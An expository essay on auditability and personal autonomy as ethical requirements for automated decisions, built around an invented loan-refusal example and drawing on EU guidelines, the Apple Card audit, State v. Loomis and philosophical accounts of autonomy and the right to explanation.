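# Auditable decisions and human autonomy as requirements for ethical AI

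## The two requirements and the terms needed to discuss them

Software now takes part in many decisions that only people used to make. Lenders use it to score loan applicants, welfare offices to work out entitlements, employers to sift job applications, and immigration authorities to grant or deny visas. Ethical codes, and later laws, have set two requirements for such decisions. The first is auditability, which means that outsiders can check a decision after it has been made. The second is that the people involved keep their personal autonomy, meaning their capacity and opportunity to govern their lives by values and reasons they accept as their own.

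An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes by a score or recommendation. A decision shaped this way still counts as automated if a person signs off on it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a similarly broad definition and contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, which reserves its higher standards for decisions that software makes alone.

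### A refused loan

In an invented example, a lender's model gives a loan applicant a score of 24, below the pass mark of 30. A loan officer sees the score and could override it, but lets it stand, and the lender refuses the loan. The applicant is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. The officer is the *overseer*, a person who reviews an AI system's output and can change or stop it.

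An outsider trying to establish later how this refusal came about would want to know what data the model received, which version of it ran that day, who had set the pass mark at 30, and what the officer looked at before letting the score stand. If the lender kept no record of this, the outsider could not reconstruct the decision.

Another question is whether the applicant or the officer was still governing anything. The applicant may not have known that a model was involved, let alone which facts about her counted. The officer could override the model, but how much control this gave the officer depends on whether an override took one click or twenty minutes of paperwork and an awkward talk with a manager.

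A decision can be auditable without a human having exercised any judgment, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a lender could keep complete records even though its loan officer accepts whatever the software recommends. An officer at another lender could weigh every case carefully but write nothing down.

### From guidelines to law

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission, presented the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, after a first draft received more than 500 comments. Two of the guidelines' seven requirements address autonomy and auditability. The other five concern robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, and the well-being of society and the environment.

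Autonomy comes under "human agency and oversight". AI systems should allow people to make informed decisions, and somebody should oversee the systems. The group named several arrangements for this oversight. A human in the loop, such as the loan officer, can step into each decision. A human on the loop watches the running system and intervenes when necessary. A human in command decides whether and when to use the system.

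That heading combines agency, which matters to the applicant as much as to anyone, with oversight, which is the officer's job. A lender can provide full oversight and still leave the applicant as powerless as before, so having a human in the loop meets at most half of the requirement.

The group put auditability under "accountability" rather than giving it its own heading. Auditability there "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes" and matters most in critical applications. The same heading includes adequate and accessible redress, meaning a way to correct a wrong decision. The guidelines also use auditability as a fallback. Decisions with a significant impact should be explainable "to the extent possible", and *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) recounts that where a model's workings can't be explained, other measures such as traceability and auditability have to take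 over.

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* cites a count of more than 75 organisations, including governments, companies and universities, that had produced similar high-level principles. In July 2020 the expert group turned its requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and for organisations that use AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) traces the EU's AI Act back to the group's work and notes that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Council of Europe developed their own principles in parallel. The Act's preamble refers to the seven principles as non-binding, but its articles turn parts of them into legal duties, including technical documentation, logs and human oversight for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Verma and colleagues find similar record-keeping provisions in Chinese rules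 on generative AI and in Australian proposals.

### Transparency, explainability, auditability, accountability

Codes and companies often use these four words interchangeably, but the words refer to different properties. The refused loan can have any of the first three without the others.

*Transparency* is the availability of information about a system: its design, its data, how it reaches decisions and where people use it. The lender is transparent if it tells the public that it scores applicants with a model, what goes into the score and what the pass mark is. *Explainability* means that a person can understand why a decision came out as it did, for example that two missed payments accounted for most of the points the applicant lacked. The lender could publish its model's code without helping her understand the decision.

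An *audit* is a structured, evidence-based check of a system or its decisions against stated criteria. *Auditability* is the property of a system and its records that lets an independent party carry out an audit and reach a verdict. The refusal is auditable if a regulator can take the stored application, run the stored version of the model, get 24 again, and then compare the officer's conduct with the lender's own policy. Verma and colleagues hold that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable, though both help.

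*Accountability* is a relation between parties. Most writers on AI start from the political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 definition, which *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) reproduces. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences as a result. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of large language models, also makes explicit the standards for judging the actor and the process for calling it to explain. Under LAAF, accountability exists only when all these elements are present. In the loan case, the actor might be the lender, the forum a financial regulator, the standards fair-lending law, the process an inspection, and the consequence a fine.

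Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without a sanction. He illustrates this with Clause 61 of Magna Carta, which allowed any four of twenty-five elected barons to bring a grievance to the king and demand redress. If he gave none, the twenty-five could use force. By that measure, a lender that answers every question about why it refused a loan is not accountable if it knows it will face no consequences for its answers.

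What the actor has to produce also depends on the forum. Cobbe and colleagues adopt Bovens's distinction between political, legal, administrative, professional and social accountability. A court reviewing the refusal needs evidence about one file. A regulator looking for discrimination needs thousands of files in a form that allows comparison, and the applicant needs something she can understand without expert help.

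The actor is always a person or an organisation. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI*, a teaching text, explains that statistical models are not morally responsible in the way that the people who build and use them are. "The model scored her at 24" therefore identifies a cause, but somebody at the lender still has to answer for relying on the score.

Writers disagree about how auditability relates to accountability. The Turing Institute splits accountability into answerability (who has to answer) and auditability (how others hold them to it). *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that act through tools such as email and databases, treats accountability as the goal, auditability as the system property that makes the goal reachable, and auditing as the process. It claims that no such system can be accountable without auditability. Its notion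 of accountability is narrower than Bovens's, since it ends once an auditor has determined whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible for any violation. Bovens's longer chain seems to fit the loan case better, because the applicant gains little if a regulator proves the refusal unlawful but can do nothing about it.

### A published rule that nobody can check

A simple, public model is not enough to make decisions auditable. Suppose the lender scores applicants with a short table of points, prints the table on its website, and keeps no records of individual cases. The applicant adds up her own points and gets 34, but the lender's letter gives her score as 24. The lender has no record to show how it reached that number.

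Nobody can now find out what happened. The software may have read an old income figure, a clerk may have mistyped something, the lender may have been using last year's table, or the officer may have entered a number out of dislike for the applicant. Each would be a different wrong with a different remedy, and the published table is consistent with all of them. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that however much an organisation discloses about a rule, people can still wonder whether it applied that rule in their case. They add that disclosure becomes outdated because organisations keep changing their systems, and some systems update themselves after every decision.

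Records are missing here, often through oversight rather than concealment. Cobbe and colleagues coin the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who design and run a system never think to record what a later reviewer would need. They suspect that the heavy emphasis on models makes this worse. Problems often start outside the model, in the purpose it serves or in what its users assume about it. Even the most faithful account of how a model reached 24 leaves out why the pass mark is 30 and whether the officer opened the file. Their remedy, which they call reviewability, is to record the human steps as well as the technical ones, from the commissioning of a system to the consequences of its decisions. They derive it from the way English courts review official decisions.

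Recording everything is not a solution either. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much material can hide the relevant part, whether or not anyone intends it to, and that indiscriminate recording creates privacy problems. Formal proof can partly settle how much a record must contain. Nian and colleagues prove that a single missing field can make it impossible to decide whether a system complied with a policy, however many events it logs.

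### A secret model that an auditor can partly check

Lenders have some legitimate reasons to keep a scoring model secret. The formula may be a trade secret. Applicants who know it may also improve the items it measures without becoming more likely to repay, which makes the score less useful. Kroll and colleagues accept both reasons but argue that a secret model can still be checked. They focus on what they call procedural regularity, which means that the organisation decided under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently in each case.

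The method relies largely on two cryptographic tools. The first is a *commitment*, a short string of characters that the lender computes from its scoring rule and publishes before any applications arrive. The string reveals nothing about the rule, but if the lender later switched to another rule, the string would no longer match. The second is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. With both, the lender could prove to the regulator that the rule it committed to gives 24 when run on this applicant's data, without showing the regulator the rule. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a regular procedure can still apply a bad policy to everyone. The proof also would not cover the officer, who is not software, and it works only for lenders that build their systems this way from the start.

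An auditor can also learn something about a secret model by testing it from the outside. Investigators of discrimination have long sent out pairs of testers who match in everything except, say, ethnicity, and compared how landlords treated them. Auditors can test software the same way, using matched applications. Kroll and colleagues rank outside testing as the least powerful method available for understanding a system. They cite a study of online advertising in which changing a user's stated gender changed the job advertisements that appeared. The study's researchers could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the result would hold beyond their own data.

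An auditor with access to an organisation's files can go further, as the Apple Card case illustrates. In 2019 customers complained that the credit card, which Goldman Sachs underwrote, gave women lower credit limits than men. New York's financial regulator investigated and published its findings (NYDFS, 2021). According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2021), the regulator reviewed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, either in how the bank treated applicants or in the effects of its model. Warwick's *Apple Card investigation finds no evidence of gender bias* reported that the regulator nevertheless criticised the bank's customer service and thought a lack of transparency may have undermined consumers' trust.

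In the Apple Card case, a regulator could audit a credit model that customers found opaque. The audit tested whether the bank had broken fair-lending law. The regulator cautioned that credit histories can carry old biases into a new model. A clean result across 400,000 files also doesn't rule out an error in any one of them, and that is what a refused applicant most wants to know about. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) rejects the view that black-box software must make critical decisions inscrutable. The Apple Card case supports the more modest claim that outsiders can answer some questions about an opaque system if they have the right records and the power to demand them.

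### Four ways of meeting the requirements

To meet the two requirements, organisations mostly rely on practices such as logging, explanation and contestation. *Logging* means that the system automatically records events while it runs, such as the data it received, the score it gave and what the officer clicked. *Explanation* tells the decision subject or the overseer why the decision came out as it did. *Contestation* means challenging a decision before someone with the power to reverse it. Explanation serves both requirements, because an applicant who knows what counted against her can change it or contest the refusal.

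*Human oversight* means that a person, such as the loan officer, can change or stop the system's output. *Independent review* is an audit or reconsideration by someone who does not answer to the people who built or run the system. A lender's own audit team does not qualify, though it may help catch faults early. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

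### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether these practices work is partly a conceptual question and partly an empirical one. Philosophical argument can establish what an applicant loses when nobody will give her a reason, and whether she loses autonomy or something else, such as fairness, but not how often this happens. Formal analysis can prove whether a given set of records is enough to answer a given question, as long as the records are accurate and the assumptions match the real system.

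Tests of AI systems show whether logs and stated reasons match what the software did, but the results apply only to the systems tested, which change quickly. Experiments on people can isolate causes, for instance by showing a score to a random half of the participants and comparing their choices with those of the rest. However, the volunteers are seldom loan officers working with a quota and a supervisor. Field data come from real officers and applicants, but officers choose which scores to override, so comparing overridden cases with the rest mixes the effect of the override with the reasons for it.

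Records of past audits show what outsiders found with the access they had, and sometimes whether anything changed afterwards. Legal cases show what a court or regulator can force an organisation to disclose or undo. These cases over-represent people with the money, persistence or lawyer to bring a claim, and most applicants who miss a pass mark by six points have none of these.

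## What it means to respect autonomy when a decision is automated

A lender does not violate anyone's autonomy just by refusing a loan, because nobody has a right to the lender's money. If the lender wronged the applicant in the example, the wrong must lie in something more specific, such as how it reached the decision, what it told her, or how much of her life depended on the answer. Philosophers mostly agree that autonomy is self-government, but they disagree about what self-government consists of, and so about which of these things matter.

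### Procedural accounts

On a procedural account, a person is autonomous if her motives stand in the right relation to the rest of her psychology, regardless of what she wants. Harry Frankfurt gave the classic version in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). One of his examples is an addict who takes a drug because he craves it, but wishes that the craving did not move him to act. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and accept them or try to change them.

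Suppose the applicant wants the loan to buy a van and work for herself, and she endorses this desire on reflection. The refusal frustrates her desire but doesn't make it any less her own. On Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts, then, she has little reason to complain that the refusal violates her autonomy.

A known weakness of such accounts is that a person's deepest wishes may come from oppressive circumstances. John Christman deals with this by considering the person's history, as Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) explain in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, a chapter of *Algorithms and Autonomy*. Christman holds that autonomy requires competence, which is the ability to reflect on one's values and act on them. It also requires authenticity, meaning that the person would not feel alienated from those values if she thought hard about them and how she came to hold them.

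Christman's condition covers a case in lending that Frankfurt's account misses. After a fourth refusal, the applicant may tell herself that she never really wanted to run a business. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that a person forms to fit the options she has left. A single refusal is unlikely to produce one. If the applicant would disown her new attitude once she saw where it came from, the attitude fails Christman's condition.

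### Relational accounts and the choice to delegate

Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), addressed the feminist criticism that philosophers of autonomy had described people as self-made individuals with no need of others. They kept the concept of autonomy but argued that people form their values within families and communities, and learn from others the skills they need to govern themselves.

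Some relational theorists treat good social conditions as a cause of autonomy, while Marina Oshana holds that they are part of what autonomy is. Oshana describes a woman who chooses to be the subservient "angel of the house". She has reflected on her values and finds the life gratifying, but she has no say in the family's major decisions and lacks the education and connections that would let her change her situation. Oshana concludes that the woman is not autonomous. In her view, autonomy requires actual power to run one's life, including some financial independence, a range of decent options and security against other people's arbitrary decisions.

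For Oshana, then, the loan refusal may matter a great deal, depending on facts outside the applicant's file. If lenders judge applications in different ways, she can apply to another and lose little time. But if they all buy the same score, she depends on whoever maintains it, wherever she applies. Rubel and colleagues make a similar point about stop-and-frisk policing in New York, where police stopped people more than 4.4 million times between 2004 and 2012. Each stop was short, but the stops were so frequent and so loosely tied to evidence of crime that many residents were constantly exposed to arbitrary power.

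The angel of the house example also bears on a common objection to worrying about automation, that handing a decision to software can itself be an autonomous choice. People let apps pick their route or invest their savings, often for good reasons. On a procedural account, the choice is autonomous if the person would stand by it on reflection. Oshana would add that the person must be able to take the decision back. That addition seems right for software, because someone who hands a decision to an app keeps control only if they can switch it off when its suggestions go bad.

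But the objection does little to defend the lender. The lender, not the applicant, delegated the decision, and the applicant's consent on page four of a form means little if every other lender uses the same form.

### Three dimensions or two

Mackenzie later divided autonomy into three dimensions. *Self-determination* is having the freedom and opportunities to make and carry out choices that matter in one's life. *Self-governance* is the ability to form values and make decisions that are one's own, which covers competence and authenticity in Christman's sense. *Self-authorization* is regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life and able to answer for it. This attitude requires self-respect, and it requires other people to treat one as having that standing.

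The refusal reduces the applicant's self-determination if the van was a real opportunity and she has no other way to pay for it. It does not affect her self-governance unless the lender misled her. Her self-authorization depends on how the lender responds if she asks why. A clerk who replies that the computer decided is treating her as someone to whom nobody owes an answer. A complaint about this treatment is hard to state in Frankfurt's terms, and applicants may well mind the treatment more than losing the money.

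In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2022) divides autonomy more simply, into authenticity and agency, to explain why policy documents use the term so differently. *Authenticity* means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are not the product of distorting outside influence. *Agency* means that she can act on them and has meaningful options. Guidelines that forbid manipulation protect authenticity, while those that insist on human control protect agency. Prunkl lists manipulation, deception and adaptive preferences as threats to authenticity, and paternalism and the loss of opportunities, freedom or competence as threats to agency. By this division, the loan refusal mainly concerns agency.

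Drawing on Christman, Prunkl also argues that watching what users do is not enough to find out whether a system manipulates them. Researchers have to give users a chance to reflect and then ask whether they endorse their decisions.

### Whose autonomy, and whose duty

Automating loan decisions can also reduce the autonomy of the loan officer and the public. The officer exercises autonomy through skilled judgment. Citizens exercise it together, by debating common rules and choosing the people who make them. *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, warns that people who receive less varied information and leave everyday reasoning to software will be less able to take part in public debate. Citizens lose autonomy more directly when a software contractor's settings decide who receives a benefit that the legislature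 created, because officials are then no longer applying the rule that the citizens' representatives made. The problem is less serious when a private lender sets a pass mark for loans.

The interests of the officer and the applicant can conflict. Giving the officer more discretion increases the officer's autonomy, but it also leaves the applicant more exposed to the officer's whims. A guideline that tells developers to protect "human autonomy" doesn't help resolve this conflict unless it specifies whose autonomy to protect.

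Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that today's AI systems are not moral agents and cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. A clock has no duty to show the time either, but it ought to be readable, and it is broken if people cannot tell the time from it. Laitinen and Sahlgren call this an "ought-to-be" norm and apply such norms to AI systems too. To work out what the norms require, they consider what a moral agent in the system's place would owe the people it affects. For example, a moral agent must not manipulate those people, so the system ought to be one that does not manipulate them.

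The duties fall on people. Clockmakers, for example, ought to make clocks that work, and sellers ought to warn customers about unreliable ones. Laitinen and Sahlgren assign similar responsibilities for AI systems to engineers, salespeople, users, maintenance staff and legislators. With so many people involved, it remains unclear who has to act when a system fails, and the vendor, the lender and the officer could each say that one of the others is responsible.

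They list paternalism among the ways to fail to respect autonomy. In the loan case, whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the lender's reason. A lender that refuses because debt would be bad for the applicant is deciding for her what is good for her, while one that refuses because it expects to lose money is not, even if it uses the same score. Her claim to respect rests on her capacity to govern herself, so she keeps it even if she has managed her money badly.

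Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that a person can autonomously consent to guidance, but they also count it as a failure of autonomy when she willingly and blindly defers to a machine instead of using her own judgment. The defence of delegation therefore holds only if the person who hands over a decision has reasons for doing so that she understands and endorses.

### Rules that people could reasonably endorse

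In *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, a later part of their book, Rubel, Castro and Pham use the value of autonomy to argue in detail for limits on automated decisions. They begin with the schools of Washington, DC, which adopted software called IMPACT that rated teachers largely by their pupils' annual test results. In 2010 the city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent, and a year later roughly the lowest 5 per cent. Losing a job is a harm, but schools may fire bad teachers, so the harm alone does not show that the firings were wrong. The system was not obviously unfair either, since its errors might have been evenly distributed.

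The argument starts from Kant's idea that people can work out for themselves what matters and live by it. Respecting someone as such a person means treating her in ways she could accept. But other people have the same standing, so she cannot insist on terms that suit only her. Rubel and colleagues borrow from John Rawls the idea that reasonable people accept fair terms of cooperation if others do too, and from T. M. Scanlon the practice of comparing one person's burden with another's. Under the resulting Reasonable Endorsement Test, an action is permissible only if it follows principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse, either because the principles fit their own values or because they are fair terms of cooperation.

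The word "could" matters because whether a lending rule is sound doesn't depend on whether the applicant likes it or whether the lender gets her signature.

Four factors determine whether people could endorse a system. *Reliability* is consistent accuracy. IMPACT did badly on reliability, since the American Statistical Association reports studies in which teachers account for only about 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores. *Responsibility* concerns whether the system judges people by things they cannot control or should not be expected to do. A teacher might raise her pupils' scores by repairing the classroom's air conditioning herself, but a school cannot reasonably demand it. *Stakes* matter because teachers might welcome even a noisy score if it were only private feedback. *Relative burden* concerns whether the system burdens some people more than others arbitrarily, without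 moral justification, or on top of a disadvantage they already have.

Whether the loan applicant could endorse a rule that deducts points for her two missed payments depends on four things: how well missed payments predict default, whether she missed them or her bank botched the transfers, how much she needs the van, and whether people from her part of town lose points that others keep. Even a system that does well on all four can be wrong because it is secret, which Rubel and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

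### State v. Loomis

*Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing*, the opening part of the book, describes their best-known case, that of Eric Loomis. Loomis denied taking part in a 2013 shooting in Wisconsin but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be. The prosecution urged the judge to consider them anyway, and the judge referred to them when sending Loomis to prison.

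The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits.

COMPAS may not have made Loomis any worse off. He had a violent criminal history, and the judge concluded that he had been driving when the shots were fired, so he might have received the same sentence without the scores. Rubel and colleagues still hold that the court wronged him, because nobody in his position could reasonably endorse being sentenced this way. Researchers associated with the tool's maker put its accuracy at about 68 per cent. Its questionnaire asks, among other things, whether the defendant's parents separated and whether either of them ever went to jail. The stakes are also high, since prison is Wisconsin's harshest punishment. The same tool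 would be easier to endorse if officials used it to allocate drug treatment or housing.

On relative burden, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court replied that this made the scores more accurate, and Rubel and colleagues agree. They think the real problem is racial disparity. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. COMPAS's maker answered that defendants with the same rating reoffended at the same rate, whatever their race.

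Both claims can be true at once, as a simplified example from Rubel and colleagues shows. A tool rates 300 Black and 150 white defendants. In both groups, 80 per cent of those rated high-risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those rated low-risk. The tool rates 200 of the Black defendants and 50 of the white ones high-risk. One in five of these high-risk defendants never reoffends, so 40 Black and 10 white defendants have an undeserved rating. They make up 13 per cent of all the Black defendants and just under 7 per cent of all the white ones. The gap is wider among defendants who never reoffend, where a third of the Black defendants and a ninth of the white ones were rated high-risk.

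Loomis is white, so he did not bear this burden. But the test requires that everyone subject to a system could endorse it, and at least some Black defendants could not.

### How far the argument holds

The responsibility factor needs care outside schools and courts. A teacher's rating is a judgment of the teacher and should reflect what she did, whereas a credit score is a forecast of whether an applicant will repay. Even if illness has reduced the applicant's income through no fault of her own, a lender can reasonably ask whether she is able to repay. Rubel and colleagues decline to give a general account of what can reasonably be asked of people, because it varies by domain. The factor is therefore of little use in lending without an argument about what borrowers should be held responsible for.

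Rubel and colleagues' case for relative burden also has a confound. They compare the simplified tool with an imaginary one that misclassifies everyone at the rate the first misclassifies Black defendants. They find the imaginary tool less objectionable, even though White defendants fare worse under it and Black defendants no better. But in their example, the police discriminate only in the world with the first tool, so a reader who shares their intuition may be reacting to the police discrimination rather than to the relative burden.

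Someone who judges actions only by their results could accept all four factors, on the grounds that unreliable systems with high stakes do damage overall. That person could condemn IMPACT without appealing to autonomy. Autonomy matters more in *Loomis*. If Loomis would have received the same sentence anyway, a critic who looks only at results can object to the practice but will struggle to say that Loomis himself has a complaint.

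Defenders of automation can reply that human officials respect people no better. Rubel and colleagues concede that people are biased, limited and at times arbitrary, and part of IMPACT's appeal was that teachers gained little by flattering the head teacher. This reply answers the objection that a machine's decision is disrespectful simply because a machine made it, but not objections based on the Reasonable Endorsement Test, which applies to a loan officer's hunch as much as to a model's score. It is useful to compare the score with the officer the lender would otherwise rely on, not with an ideal officer.

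Mistakes may be harder to correct when a decision is automated than when a person makes it. A head teacher who has misread a file can read it again, though some won't. The Houston school district, which used a similar rating system, refused to correct errors in individual teachers' scores because rerunning the analysis for the whole district would have cost money and might have changed everyone else's results.

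### Information and the ability to plan

Bram Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) adds an objection that can apply even to accurate and fair decisions. When opaque software makes life-changing decisions, the people affected cannot tell what caused the outcome, which keeps them from shaping their lives by their own goals. If the applicant knows that missed payments led to her rejection, she can set up a standing order and apply again in a year. If she knows only that she scored 24, she might change jobs or close an old account, either of which could lower her score further. She needs to know what caused the decision, and she can learn that without seeing the model's code.

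Rubel and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom the Red Cross turned down for a job. A background-check company had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. Taylor then found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. If nobody had told her about the error, she could have spent years trying to improve her CV, even though nothing was wrong with it.

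They add that understanding one's situation has value even when one cannot change it. An applicant who was refused a loan because of her age cannot change her age, but knowing the reason can help her stop blaming herself. They think other considerations can outweigh the claim to such information, and whether that claim supports a legal right to an explanation is a separate question. A loan officer who gives no reasons prevents applicants from planning just as an opaque model does, so the complaint applies to unexplained decisions by people as well as by machines.

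### The overseer's autonomy within a skilled domain

Much of this literature concerns the people affected by decisions, but *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) considers the people who make decisions with AI's help. It focuses on autonomy within a domain of skill, such as medicine or lending, which a person can lose at work while running the rest of her life as before. This autonomy consists of the competence to make informed judgments in the domain and values within it that are authentically one's own.

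Competence suffers because AI systems seldom show when they are failing. People can see that a shovel is damaged, and a radiologist can see that a patient is not holding still for a scan, but an officer cannot tell a wrong score of 24 from a right one by looking at it. Buijsman and colleagues argue that the lack of such signs disables metacognition, the sense of certainty or doubt by which people monitor their own thinking. Without a prompt to doubt, the officer cannot tell when to stop relying on the score and examine the file. Over time, the officer may also lose the skill to examine it.

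The threat to values is harder to notice. An officer who sees scores all day might slowly come to regard part-time workers as bad risks, without ever deciding to. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a slanted writing assistant, and the opinions they stated afterwards leaned the same way. Only 10 per cent noticed the slant when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it did not. A person who does not know that her values have shifted cannot judge whether the new ones fit who she is. Buijsman and colleagues conjecture that such shifts build up over years of use, but the experiments they cite measured effects only shortly after use.

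Buijsman and colleagues propose several remedies, beginning with warning signals. Software can alert the officer when an application looks unlike anything in the model's training data, or point out facts the model ignores. For example, NarxCare, an American tool that flags possible opioid addiction from a patient's purchases, can count painkillers bought for a pet. Supporting software could identify prescriptions from vets.

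Another remedy is to stop having people correct a machine that does the same task. In a Swedish study of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read the scans independently, and a woman had further tests if either flagged her scan. This arrangement caught more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists did, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill. A lender could copy this by having the loan officer judge each file before seeing the score. Where people and software must share a task, regular practice without the software can maintain people's skills, as it does for pilots. To protect users' values, the paper recommends systems that adapt to those values and deliberate friction, such as pauses for reflection.

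The paper acknowledges that evidence for warning signals is still missing and that design can do little if people are punished at work for disagreeing with the tool. Doctors who override NarxCare by prescribing more than it advises can be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences, however the screen is designed.

Delegation can be harmless here too. Hardly anyone regrets being worse at mental arithmetic because of calculators, and a programmer who relies on an AI assistant may achieve more than before. But calculators rarely fail, and their serious failures are easy to spot. Buijsman and colleagues worry much more about losing control over decisions and values than about losing control over a technique.

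A lender could reasonably argue that loan officers, as employees who apply its policy, have no claim to their own values about risk. Their competence still matters for the applicant's sake, because an officer who cannot tell a bad score from a good one cannot protect her.

### Turning autonomy into design questions

Several researchers have tried to give developers practical ways to account for autonomy. *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (2020), by Rafael Calvo and colleagues, applies a model called METUX to a video recommender. The model separates six spheres in which technology affects people: adoption, interface, task, behaviour, life and society. Separating them matters because effects in different spheres can contradict each other. A recommender may make it easy to find a video but also lead the user to spend more of her evening watching than she intended. Calvo and colleagues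 also stress that such algorithms serve third parties and are not impartial extensions of the user.

METUX draws on psychological research into people's need to feel autonomous, which limits what it can establish about whether they are autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren distinguish the sense of autonomy from autonomy itself, and a skilfully manipulated user may have a strong sense of autonomy. A pleasant application form would improve the loan applicant's experience but leave her just as dependent on the score.

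*Asking the right questions* (Subías-Beltrán, Unceta and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of questions that links design choices to dimensions of autonomy and to stages of the decision process, and assigns the questions to roles in the organisation. According to Esade, there are 39 questions, shared among managers, business teams, designers and developers. Assigning each question to a role is an improvement on Laitinen and Sahlgren's account, which left responsibility unresolved. The weakness is that the organisation examines itself, so a lender with an interest in fast refusals may find its own answers satisfactory.

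Some possible answers are technical. In *Respect for Autonomy in the Machine Learning Pipeline*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and colleagues (2023) look for risks to autonomy at each stage of building a model. They point out that designers usually force a model to give an answer, so users cannot see how uncertain the answer is. They propose a model that gives no answer when its uncertainty passes a set threshold. At the lender, the officer would then receive some files without a score and have to read them to form a view.

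## Why decisions should be open to examination and challenge

A lender could score people accurately, by standards they would accept, and still refuse to let anyone check its work. The four main arguments against such a refusal start from different premises and support different demands, so a lender could meet one demand but not another.

### Checking finds errors

The most practical argument is that automated decisions sometimes go wrong, some of the errors stay hidden until somebody looks for them, and looking is less of a burden than leaving them uncorrected.

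*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) describes an Australian system that searched for people who had been overpaid benefits. The software spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year, regardless of when they had earned it. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits in the other half. The software counts her as earning $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she claimed benefits. Her debt notice would look plausible to anyone who saw nothing else. Once public campaigns had explained the method, people could correct mistaken debts without finding out how the system had handled their own case.

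Other errors show up only when someone compares many decisions. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes the American case against iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out older applicants. An applicant could not have detected this from a single rejection letter. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, could show it because it could compare the software's outputs across applicants.

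Because this argument is about results, it supports giving the job of examining decisions to whoever can find errors with the fewest resources. That may be an inspector with a sample of files, in which case the refused applicant need not be shown anything. The argument also weakens as systems become more accurate.

### People need to plan and to defend their interests

Vredenburgh's own argument gives the applicant a personal claim. Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose a burden that is tolerable for everyone involved.

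People have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them under an institution's rules. With it, they can help shape the rules, adapt their behaviour to them, and get mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh holds that this interest becomes important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, either because the institution coerces them or because it distributes goods they can hardly do without. Credit may well be such a good, unlike a shop's loyalty card.

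Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that most people need explanations to act on evidence of wrongdoing. This answers a possible objection, that people need the evidence more than the explanations. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. The employers all used personality tests, and all rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it. To judge whether a test is objectionable, they need to know why the employer thinks it is relevant to the job.

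A detailed explanation is useless to most people, a simple one may be wrong, and one tailored to each person is expensive. Vredenburgh therefore asks institutions only for a high-level account of their rules and the reasons for them, and for free experts who can help people use it. Welfare caseworkers in Indiana used to provide this help. After the state automated its eligibility checks, people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call about what they had left out. Free experts also protect autonomy by letting people get on with their lives without having to study every institution that affects them.

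How much explanation a lender owes depends on the market. Vredenburgh thinks that if the government required banks to use several different scoring models, a personalised explanation of any one of them would matter less. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh concedes that the right does not cover low-stakes decisions and that, where people have few ways to get something they need, creating more can be better than explaining the existing ones.

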